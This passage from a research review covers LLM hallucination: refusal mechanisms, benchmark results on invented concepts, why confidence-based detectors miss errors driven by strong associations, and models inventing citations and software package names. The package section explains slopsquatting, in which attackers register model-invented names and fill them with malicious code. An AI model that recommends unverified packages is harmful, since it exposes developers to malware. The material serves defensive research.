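Like the steering experiments, these interventions used feature values well above normal. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also did not make the model refuse the same question about Michael Jordan, so these features account for only part of the mechanism.

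### Models that answer by default

Some models seem to have the opposite default. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the end of its training data. The model got about two-thirds of these 153 wrong and refused none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, most of which mentioned a year. It therefore seemed to refuse because a question mentioned a date, not because it lacked the fact. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes such differences to post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly.

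Kazei then pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions about later events that it had previously answered wrongly. With a push slightly smaller than the model's usual internal values, 97% of its replies began with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but the model usually went on to answer, and only 30% ended as refusals. When Kazei pushed the model the opposite way on 30 questions it had refused, up to 77% of the refusals became wrong answers. Pushing along this direction controlled how a reply began but didn't uncover knowledge the model had been withholding.

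Kazei also searched all 32,768 features for one that marked confabulation and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer formats. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) reported in *HalluSAE* that a small set of features drives errors in Gemma 2 9B. The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose features that favoured a particular wrong token over the right one, and such features can differ between subjects, so they need not include a general marker of confabulation.

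The internal activity of the four Bielik models clearly separated famous athletes' names from obscure or invented ones at every model size, but the models almost never refused or hedged. Brzezinka collected 2,520 of their answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged answer.

Signals that work on one set of questions may also weaken on another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal numbers of newer open-weight models to detect unanswerable questions. For Gemma 4 31B, the average AUROC was 0.976 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.757 when they came from different ones. On one widely used dataset, a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.94, so a high score doesn't prove that a model internally represents whether it can answer. Such detectors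 can also fail when a wrong answer follows a strong association in the training data.

### How PhantomBench tests invented concepts

*PhantomBench* measures what models do when a question contains a name that doesn't exist. Its creators built more than 60,000 invented concepts and tested models in three steps:

1. They made names out of parts of real ones. For events, conferences and similar entities, they joined frequent structural patterns to rarer words from the same category. "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" became "Methods in Intelligent Human", and "Battle for" and "Wagner" became "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, they replaced half of the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule".
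2. They searched for each name in Dolma, a 2.3-trillion-token collection of web pages, papers, code and books, and discarded any with an exact match in one of four styles of capitalisation.
3. They asked models whether the concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained. Denying that the concept exists, expressing doubt and asking for context all counted as abstention.

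Every answer that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination. Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on average 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The rate varied much more between models than between the two types of question. Across all questions, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

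The creators also tested more models on a smaller set of about 1,000 invented terms. The table shows some of the hallucination rates.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

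The researchers conclude that models fabricate more when a question assumes that something exists. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, fits this explanation best. It almost never accepted invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but it supplied a place for 73% of them when the question assumed they did.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates and places also presuppose existence, yet Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer errors on date questions than on direct questions about existence. Questions about meaning are also easier to answer by guessing, since a model can build a plausible definition from the parts of a term. For invented events and other entities, the gap disappeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was about 29% on both existence and meaning questions.

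The researchers read 64 abstentions and found that 11 (17%) still contained false information about related concepts.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for questions about the location of invented entities fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3's rate for questions about the meaning of invented terms rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion.

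Models that write out their reasoning before answering did well on direct questions about existence but mostly badly on the others. More reasoning did not make this worse. Raising GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning reduced its rate on place questions about terms from 73% to 44%. But some runs at the medium setting reached the length limit before answering, and the figures exclude these.

Training on legal or medical text had mixed effects. SaulLM, a legal model based on Mistral 7B, gave information about 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original model. MedGemma, a medical model, did much better than the general Gemma 3 model of the same size, giving information about 47% of invented terms compared with 90%.

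### Abstaining on real concepts

*PhantomBench* also includes real concepts that appear at least 500 times in Dolma, to test whether models abstain selectively. Most models did distinguish between the two groups, abstaining more often on invented concepts than on these common ones. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their good result reflects general caution rather than better recognition. Training a model to abstain can increase this caution, but the model may then refuse more questions it could have answered.

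The researchers also tested rare real concepts, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. This agrees with the evidence from Bielik that models treat obscure and invented names alike. The researchers therefore suggest using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are harder to test at scale. The similarity also means that a model's abstention may be a poor guide to whether an obscure package or paper exists.

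### Problems with the benchmark

Some supposedly invented concepts may be real. The Dolma corpus ends in 2023 and omits some earlier writing, and an exact search misses concepts that are worded differently.

Some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", also have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the term as a skin reaction to the drug has interpreted it sensibly. The benchmark would still count the answer as a hallucination unless it expressed doubt. Two human raters found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. Questions about meaning may therefore overstate how often models mistake an invented name for a real one. An answer that gives a year for a nonexistent event is clearer evidence of fabrication.

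Many of the tested models are small, and even the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. The rates are therefore best used to compare question types, not to estimate how current chatbots perform.

### Results for stronger models

Error rates are lower in tests of stronger models, but the questions in those tests also make it easier to decline. For *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of 200 invented bacteria. Some names were obviously false, such as "Blue Apple", while others combined a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus". The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of answers, and the weakest did so in about 65%. Two of the three versions of the question explicitly allowed the model to answer that it had no information. Asking a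 model to rate its knowledge is also more like asking whether the bacterium exists than asking a question that assumes it does. Most models in *PhantomBench* did comparatively well on direct questions about existence.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 frontier and near-frontier models about thousands of people, tools and papers, and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. Fictional people and tools scored 0.02 or less out of 1 for recognition. Invented biographies and refusals both scored zero, so these scores don't show how often the models fabricated answers.

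Li and Shi also asked models which of two names they recognised better. When one name was fictional and the model clearly knew the other, it almost never chose the fictional one. Otherwise, the rankings followed general fame. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how many of the 36 models recognised each name, but barely correlated with its own earlier answers about the names it knew. Current models can therefore reject an invented name in an easy comparison, but their reports of their own knowledge are less reliable when both names are real.

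### Recognising a name while writing it

All these tests put the name in the question. A request for papers on a familiar topic contains no unfamiliar name that could trigger a refusal, and each part of the reference the model then writes may be familiar even if the whole is not. Ferrando and colleagues measured their features on the last token of a name. If the signal appears equally late when the model is writing a name, the model has already written most of the invented name by then.

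Evidence suggests that a model's internal numbers can reveal fabricated details as the model writes them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used web searches to label fabricated names, dates and citations in models' answers, then trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect them from these numbers. The probes worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters and did far better than methods based on uncertainty. But the probes are separate from the model, so their success does not show that the model would use the same information to stop or correct itself.

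## Why strong associations make false answers confident

Many methods for detecting hallucinations assume that a model is less confident when it guesses than when it recalls a fact. This assumption fails when the training data contain a strong association that points to one answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) study these associations in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* and call them spurious correlations, meaning patterns that usually predict an answer but don't determine it. Their example is a surname ending in "kov", which makes a Russian birthplace likely. A model that has no information about a person with such a surname may still name a Russian city as their birthplace with high confidence.

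### Four measures of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability of the answer's tokens, agreement between repeated answers, a score that the model reports, or assertive wording.

Detectors based on token probability usually adjust for the length of the answer, as perplexity does. For an answer of N tokens,

perplexity = P(answer)^(−1/N).

A three-token package name with a probability of 0.06 has a perplexity of about 2.55, roughly what it would be if the model had two or three equally likely options at each step. Entropy is a related measure that covers all the possible next tokens, not just the one in the answer. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Detectors flag answers with high perplexity or entropy as possible hallucinations.

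Researchers measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, first groups answers that mean the same thing. Disagreement suggests that the model is guessing, but consistent answers can still be wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that common detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. It also found that restructuring the prompt changed some models' answers to more than half the questions in a medical benchmark, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

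A self-reported confidence score is a number the model generates when asked how sure it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such scores may reflect learned rhetoric instead of internal uncertainty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right only about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. Scores can also be too low. On one set of easier tasks in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 80.5% but were right 92% of the time.

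Assertive wording, meaning the absence of hedges such as "probably", can give a very different impression of a model's confidence from a numerical score. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number.

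### An experiment with surnames

Wang and colleagues created 20,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. They controlled the link between surnames and attributes with a number ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, the researchers picked one at random from all the possible values. If there were 100 cities (an invented number) and ρ was 0.9, the share of people with a given surname who came from its assigned city would be

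0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901, or about 90%.

They trained models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 text templates for each person, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. To test the detectors, they took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create people the models had never seen. They asked the models for the birthplaces of both groups, and each detector had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about the new ones.

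Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. The models increasingly gave the new people the city assigned to their surname, with little sign of uncertainty. Perplexity, entropy and probes of the models' internal numbers all became less useful. The detectors also did badly when the researchers added the fictional people to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

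The association doesn't have to involve the person's name. In a further test, the researchers linked one attribute, such as profession, to a fixed way of phrasing the question. Perplexity was an almost perfect detector without this link and a poor one when the link was strong.

A confident answer in this experiment can be well calibrated. For a real person with the same surname from the same population, a 90% forecast for the assigned city would be about right. Answers about the altered people count as hallucinations because those people don't exist. The experiment therefore shows that remembered answers are hard for detectors to distinguish from well-founded guesses, not that confident guesses are usually wrong.

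### Training the models to refuse

Next, Wang and colleagues added training examples in which the correct reply to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". They tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The two groups had similar names, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing whenever a name looked unusual.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also gave fewer correct answers about known people, mostly because they refused questions they should have answered. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million, but this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

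The errors went in both directions, so the models had become worse at telling the two groups apart, rather than just more likely to answer. One possible reason is that when the surname predicts most answers, training does less to teach a model to distinguish people by their full names, and only the full name shows whether the model has seen a person before.

Refusal training on some attributes also did little for the others, even when ρ was 0.

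### Tests on real questions

Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate the strength of associations. They took factual questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short questions with one correct answer, and had each model answer every question ten times. They then compared the things named in the question with the things named in the most common answer:

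J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one).

If 80 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, J is 0.08.

One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The phrase "computer scientist" had a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

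The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by J and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In groups with higher J, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. For GPT-OSS and Qwen, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to token probabilities or internal numbers. These detectors all got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

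This agrees with the surname experiment but is weaker evidence. J doesn't distinguish misleading associations from true ones. For example, "France" and "Paris" often appear together because Paris is the capital of France. Questions with a high J may also differ in subject, fame or difficulty, and the researchers couldn't change the association while keeping the question the same.

An association may also override a fact the model has stored. In the Adve example, the researchers think the model had probably seen the right answer in training, since Adve's Wikipedia page gives it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, likewise found that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

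### Why generalising produces confident guesses

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a simplified mathematical model. Each case is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. In some regions, an association predicts the label with 99% accuracy. In the rest, the labels are random, so a learner can only memorise them. The learner predicts a new point's label from its similarity to the training points, and the absolute value of the learner's output is its confidence.

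The best prediction for an unseen point is the average label at that location. Where the association favours +1, this is

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

Where the association favours −1, the average is −0.98, and where the labels are random, it is 0. The researchers prove, under technical assumptions, that a learner that memorises all its training examples and predicts new cases well approaches these values as the training data grow. A detector that flags low confidence therefore catches guesses about random facts but misses guesses based on the association, whose confidence is close to 0.98.

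A learner could avoid confident false answers by treating every case as unrelated to every other. It would be confident only about cases it had memorised, and any guess would be easy to detect. But it would be unable to generalise, so it would learn nothing about the next Russian from a thousand others with similar surnames. Making the learner smooth out irregularities doesn't help, because it still uses the association and also forgets the random labels it saw in training.

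The proof concerns kernel regression, an older method that approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, so it may not describe a commercial chatbot well. The proof also covers only detectors that apply a fixed threshold to the learner's output. A system that kept a separate record of what it had seen could still recognise an unseen case.

### From false attributes to invented names

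In the surname experiment, the nonexistent name is in the question, not in the model's answer. The result should also apply to names a model invents, if the request and the convention together strongly suggest one name that happens to be unused.

Many conventions don't narrow the choice this much. In the earlier registry example, each guess had a probability of only 1/600, so a detector based on probability or agreement would have a good chance of catching it. But suppose a request for a weather package led the model to give "weather-client" a probability of 0.9. The name would look as certain as one the model remembered, whether or not the package existed. How much confidence a convention produces therefore depends on how many plausible names it leaves, not on how regular the format is.

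In the theoretical model, an association that produces high confidence is also right 99% of the time. Invented names are more dangerous because a naming convention can make one name seem obvious even if nobody ever used it, so confident guesses are not necessarily right most of the time.

Short package names probably meet these conditions more often than complete references do. A topic may suggest a particular author or journal, but it usually leaves many plausible titles. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They gave models 50 passages originally published with a fabricated reference and asked for the missing reference. The models' titles had little in common with the published fabrications, averaging 0.34 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The passages therefore don't seem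 to lead every writer or model to the same invented title, though this comparison doesn't show how often one model repeats its own.

A direct test would need a synthetic registry. Researchers could vary how strongly each request points to one name, leave some of those names unregistered, and measure whether detectors fail as they did for birthplaces.

### Asking the model who wrote a paper

An older method uses the uncertainty that remains in invented references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched the web for exact matches. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented. Topaz and colleagues put the rate at 35.3% for five models first released in 2026, tested on biomedical passages without web search. The tasks are too different for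 the two figures to show a trend.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested whether a model could identify papers it had invented without searching for them. In direct queries, they asked the model whether a paper existed. In indirect queries, they asked who wrote it, using three separate sessions so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answer. The same model then estimated how far the three lists overlapped. For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.878 for the indirect query and 0.887 for the best direct query. The indirect query worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both kinds worked best for every model.

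The indirect query works when the model has many plausible authors to pick from. Suppose that it considers 20 author lists equally likely for an invented title. The chance that three separate answers are the same is

20 × (1/20)³ = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If an association gives one list a probability of 0.9, the chance that three independent answers all agree is at least 0.9³, or about 73%. A check that relies on such agreement would then usually accept the invented list.

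GPT-4 did something similar with titles it had invented. One of them, "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", resembles a real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*, and in all three sessions GPT-4 named that textbook's authors, Hillier and Lieberman. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. These cases are the closest evidence that the surname result extends to invented references, because a strong association between title and author made a nonexistent work look familiar.

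Consistency checks can also reject real papers. When the models Topaz and colleagues tested named a real paper but got its authors wrong, they typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. If the invented co-authors changed between sessions, a check that compared full author lists would flag the paper. Comparing only first authors would avoid some of these false alarms, but first authors are easier to guess from a topic.

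### Errors that repeat

For a newer test in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized commercial models for references several times and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three bibliographic databases. References that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references it gave in at least two runs. A follow-up search on a sample of 75 unmatched references found that 8 were also real.

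Repetition is therefore a useful filter for references, but it discards many real ones and lets some invented ones through. It should work less well for package names if models repeat the same invented names.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time. It counts an error as repeated if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's standard answer. The table shows how well four detectors separated correct answers from repeated errors and from other errors, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

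| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly because the researchers selected errors with no disagreement for it to measure. The decline of the other three is more informative. In larger models, errors that varied between answers became much less common, but errors that repeated did not. High agreement may therefore be a weaker sign of correctness than it appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

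Asking a second model may help if its associations differ. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Naser found that 95.6% of reference titles given by three or more models matched real publications, compared with 16.5% of those given by just one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

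The question format probably explains part of this difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so models can easily pick the same one, while an open request for references allows a vast number of false titles. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence that a long, distinctive title is real than that a short package name is, because several models could build the same short name from the same convention.

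## Invented software packages and API calls

Different models sometimes invent the same package name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models and found 104 nonexistent package names that all five had produced. Shared inventions matter more for packages than for papers, because anyone can create a package with the invented name and put malicious code in it.

### From a name to running code

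A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can download from a registry such as PyPI or npm and reuse. Using one takes three steps:

1. An install command, such as `pip install opencv-python`, downloads the package from the registry.
2. An import statement, such as `import cv2`, loads a module (a unit of code inside the package) into a program.
3. An API call, such as `cv2.imread("photo.png")`, uses something the module provides, in this case a function that reads an image. API stands for application programming interface, the set of functions and parameters that a library or online service offers to other programs.

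The install command and the import statement use different names for the same library. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) uses this pair to show why a checker has to match import names to package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that two packages can also contain modules with the same name, so an import statement doesn't always show which package a program needs.

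When a Python program calls an invented function, it usually stops with an error message and the developer has to fix the code. Installing an invented package also fails, as long as the registry has nothing under that name. But anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the install command succeeds and can run the attacker's code on the developer's computer.

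This attack is called slopsquatting, a word coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, according to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages and wait for someone to mistype a name. A slopsquatter instead collects invented names from models' answers and registers those. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160 in model fees.

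Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier test by Bar Lanyado, who published a package under a name that a model had invented. People downloaded it, and some built it into other software. An attacker could do the same with a malicious package, but the model has to give the same name to someone else later for the attack to work. Attackers therefore care about how often a model repeats an invented name as well as how often it invents one.

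### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other half were tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked the same model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages.

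The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% for Python and 4.00% for JavaScript.

Two of the results fit the idea that models invent names when they go beyond what they remember well. Models that named a wider range of packages also tended to invent more packages. In Python, all 16 models invented more names for questions and packages that had become popular in the past year.

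### Names that come back

To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% never reappeared.

Many of these names were therefore probably among the model's most likely outputs, not unlikely ones picked by chance. The rate of invention rose slightly when the researchers restricted models to their more probable tokens, which supports this explanation. Raising the temperature also increased the rate, to 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the highest setting.

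The test covered only four models and only Python. It also started from names that a model had already produced once, which favours names it produces often. Even so, it shows a weakness in checks that rely on agreement between repeated answers, because they would accept the 43% of names that the model repeated every time.

### How close the invented names were to real ones

Spracklen and colleagues also measured the edit distance from each invented Python name to the nearest real one. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. For example, turning "numpy" into "scipy" takes three replacements.

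Of 76,489 distinct invented package names, 13.4% were one or two edits from a real name, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more. The researchers conclude that most of the names were not simple misspellings.

The invented names may still have followed naming conventions. A name that joins a common prefix to an unusual subject can fit the convention perfectly and still be many edits from any real package name, while a very short name may be close to a real one by chance. Edit distance is therefore a poor test of whether a name follows a convention, although it is a good test for misspellings.

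Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm, so the models may have remembered a real name but attached it to the wrong language. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because npm had about five million packages. Outdated knowledge explained very little, because only 0.17% of the names belonged to packages that had been removed from PyPI.

### Results from 2026

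In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, collecting 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in these answers did not exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name.

The two measures rank the models differently. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of affected answers. It ranked lowest on the second measure mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

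Churilov concludes that the newer models are at about the level of the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed. Only one of the five, DeepSeek V3.2, is an open-weight model. The rates for each language show a less even picture:

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% | 4.00% |
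| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.95% | 2.67% |

All five newer models invent JavaScript packages at a lower rate than the best 2024 model, but none has a lower rate for Python. Churilov suggests that Python's naming is harder to learn because it mixes several styles and package names often differ from module names. Registry size can't explain the change, since npm was already much larger than PyPI in 2024, when JavaScript had the higher rate.

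The methods may explain part of the difference. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, which gave fewer than one package name per answer on average. Spracklen and colleagues got about four per sample, mostly by asking for lists of packages. In one of their two questions, they instructed the model to begin its reply with a package name, which ruled out answering that the task needed none.

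This could also explain why Stack Overflow questions produced higher rates than the model-written tasks in almost every test in 2024, but lower rates for every model in 2026. Many Stack Overflow questions don't need a package, so a model that has to name one anyway may be more likely to guess.

The 2026 rates could also be too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data. The study didn't test coding agents that can look up a package before recommending it. It is strong evidence that models still invent packages from memory, but it doesn't reliably show how much the rate has changed.

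### The 104 shared names

The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names. All five produced 104 of these names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. The shared names are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for about 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of the shared names could reach users of all five models.

In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. The two results are compatible because most invented names can be unique to one model even if a few shared names come up very often.

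Of the 104 names, 54 are a single edit from a registered package. Churilov doesn't use a limit of two edits, because PyPI and npm now have so many packages that 81 of the 104 names are within two edits of one. Even a distance of one edit doesn't prove that the invented name is a misspelling of the registered one.

Churilov offers two hypotheses for why models from different companies invent the same package name. The first is that developers train their models on similar public text, where tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of its module. The second is that models apply a naming convention too widely.

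Churilov's example of an over-extended convention is `@ember/service`. Many npm names begin with a scope, which is an @ sign followed by the name of the owner, and the rest of the name identifies one of the owner's packages. Developers who use Ember, a JavaScript framework, write `@ember/service` in import statements. It looks like a separate package, but Ember ships the module inside its main package, and there is nothing to install under that name. (Ember's developers own the scope, so an outsider can't register it.)

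This example fits both explanations. `@ember/service` probably appears many times in the training data in correct import statements, so models may be repeating a real name in the wrong place instead of composing a new one.

Other examples in the study fit the convention hypothesis better. In code using OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent package `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` alongside the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Both names consist of the word "exporter", a type of data and a destination, and the invented one is a plausible new combination. The `@opentelemetry` scope already has an owner, so an outsider can't register this name either.

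Nobody has tested the two hypotheses against each other, but researchers could do so by searching an open training corpus for the 104 names. If most appeared there, the models would probably be copying, and if few did, the convention would be the better explanation.

### Correct code counted as invention

Churilov's study also shows how easily a count of invented names can be too high. Earlier versions of it compared the names with saved package lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. A correct `import cv2` can then look like an invention, because the package is named `opencv-python`.

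For the November 2026 version, Churilov first removed names that were not invented, including import names that belong to real packages. Churilov then checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if its package was created only after the model's answer.

The full set of corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed:

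- 189 were module names from correct import statements
- 51 named packages that were already in the registry at the time of the answer
- 44 were names that the registry would not accept
- 11 had an unclear status
- 1 was a spelling variant of a real package name.

Import names accounted for the largest correction for every model. The earlier list of names invented by all five models also included 26 Python names that came only from correct import statements.

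Some mistakes probably remain. The table that Churilov used to match import names with packages covers only about 1,157 common ones, so real packages with rarer mismatches between the two names still count as inventions. The study could also have missed some inventions, because it overlooked install commands in less common formats and read only the first package in each `pip install` command.

A registry check can also miss an invented package if a real one happens to have the same name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, describe a case in which a model recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI does have a package with that name, but it is an unrelated machine learning tool from 2015.

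### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov was able to study whether publishing invented names leads people to register them because the list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026. Churilov had reported the list privately the day before to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. The list remained public until 7 November. Churilov wrote the analysis plan before checking which names people had registered.

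People had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. The rate was almost the same for the shared names, which had been exposed (1 of 104, or 1.0%), as for the others, which had not (24 of 2,178, or 1.1%).

The main test compared 87 of the exposed names with 101 similar names that four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 exposed names and two of the 101 others, a difference in registration rate of −2.0 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to +2.5).

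The study therefore detected no effect of publication, but it was too small to detect a modest one. From a normal registration rate of 1%, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10.5% or more. The interval is narrower than this suggests, but an increase of 2.5 points would still more than triple a rate of 1%. The list may also have had few readers, since users downloaded the archived copy 20 times and made one public copy of the repository.

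It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was a placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name, and a third was empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. Even a few malicious registrations could undermine training meant to make a model unlearn invented names, if that training uses the registry to decide which names are valid.

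Separately, the models suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware before the study began. The models may not have invented these names, since they could have learned them while the malicious packages were still in the registry. But the danger is similar if an attacker can register the name again.

None of these figures shows how many developers have installed a malicious package because a model recommended it.

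### When the user supplies the name

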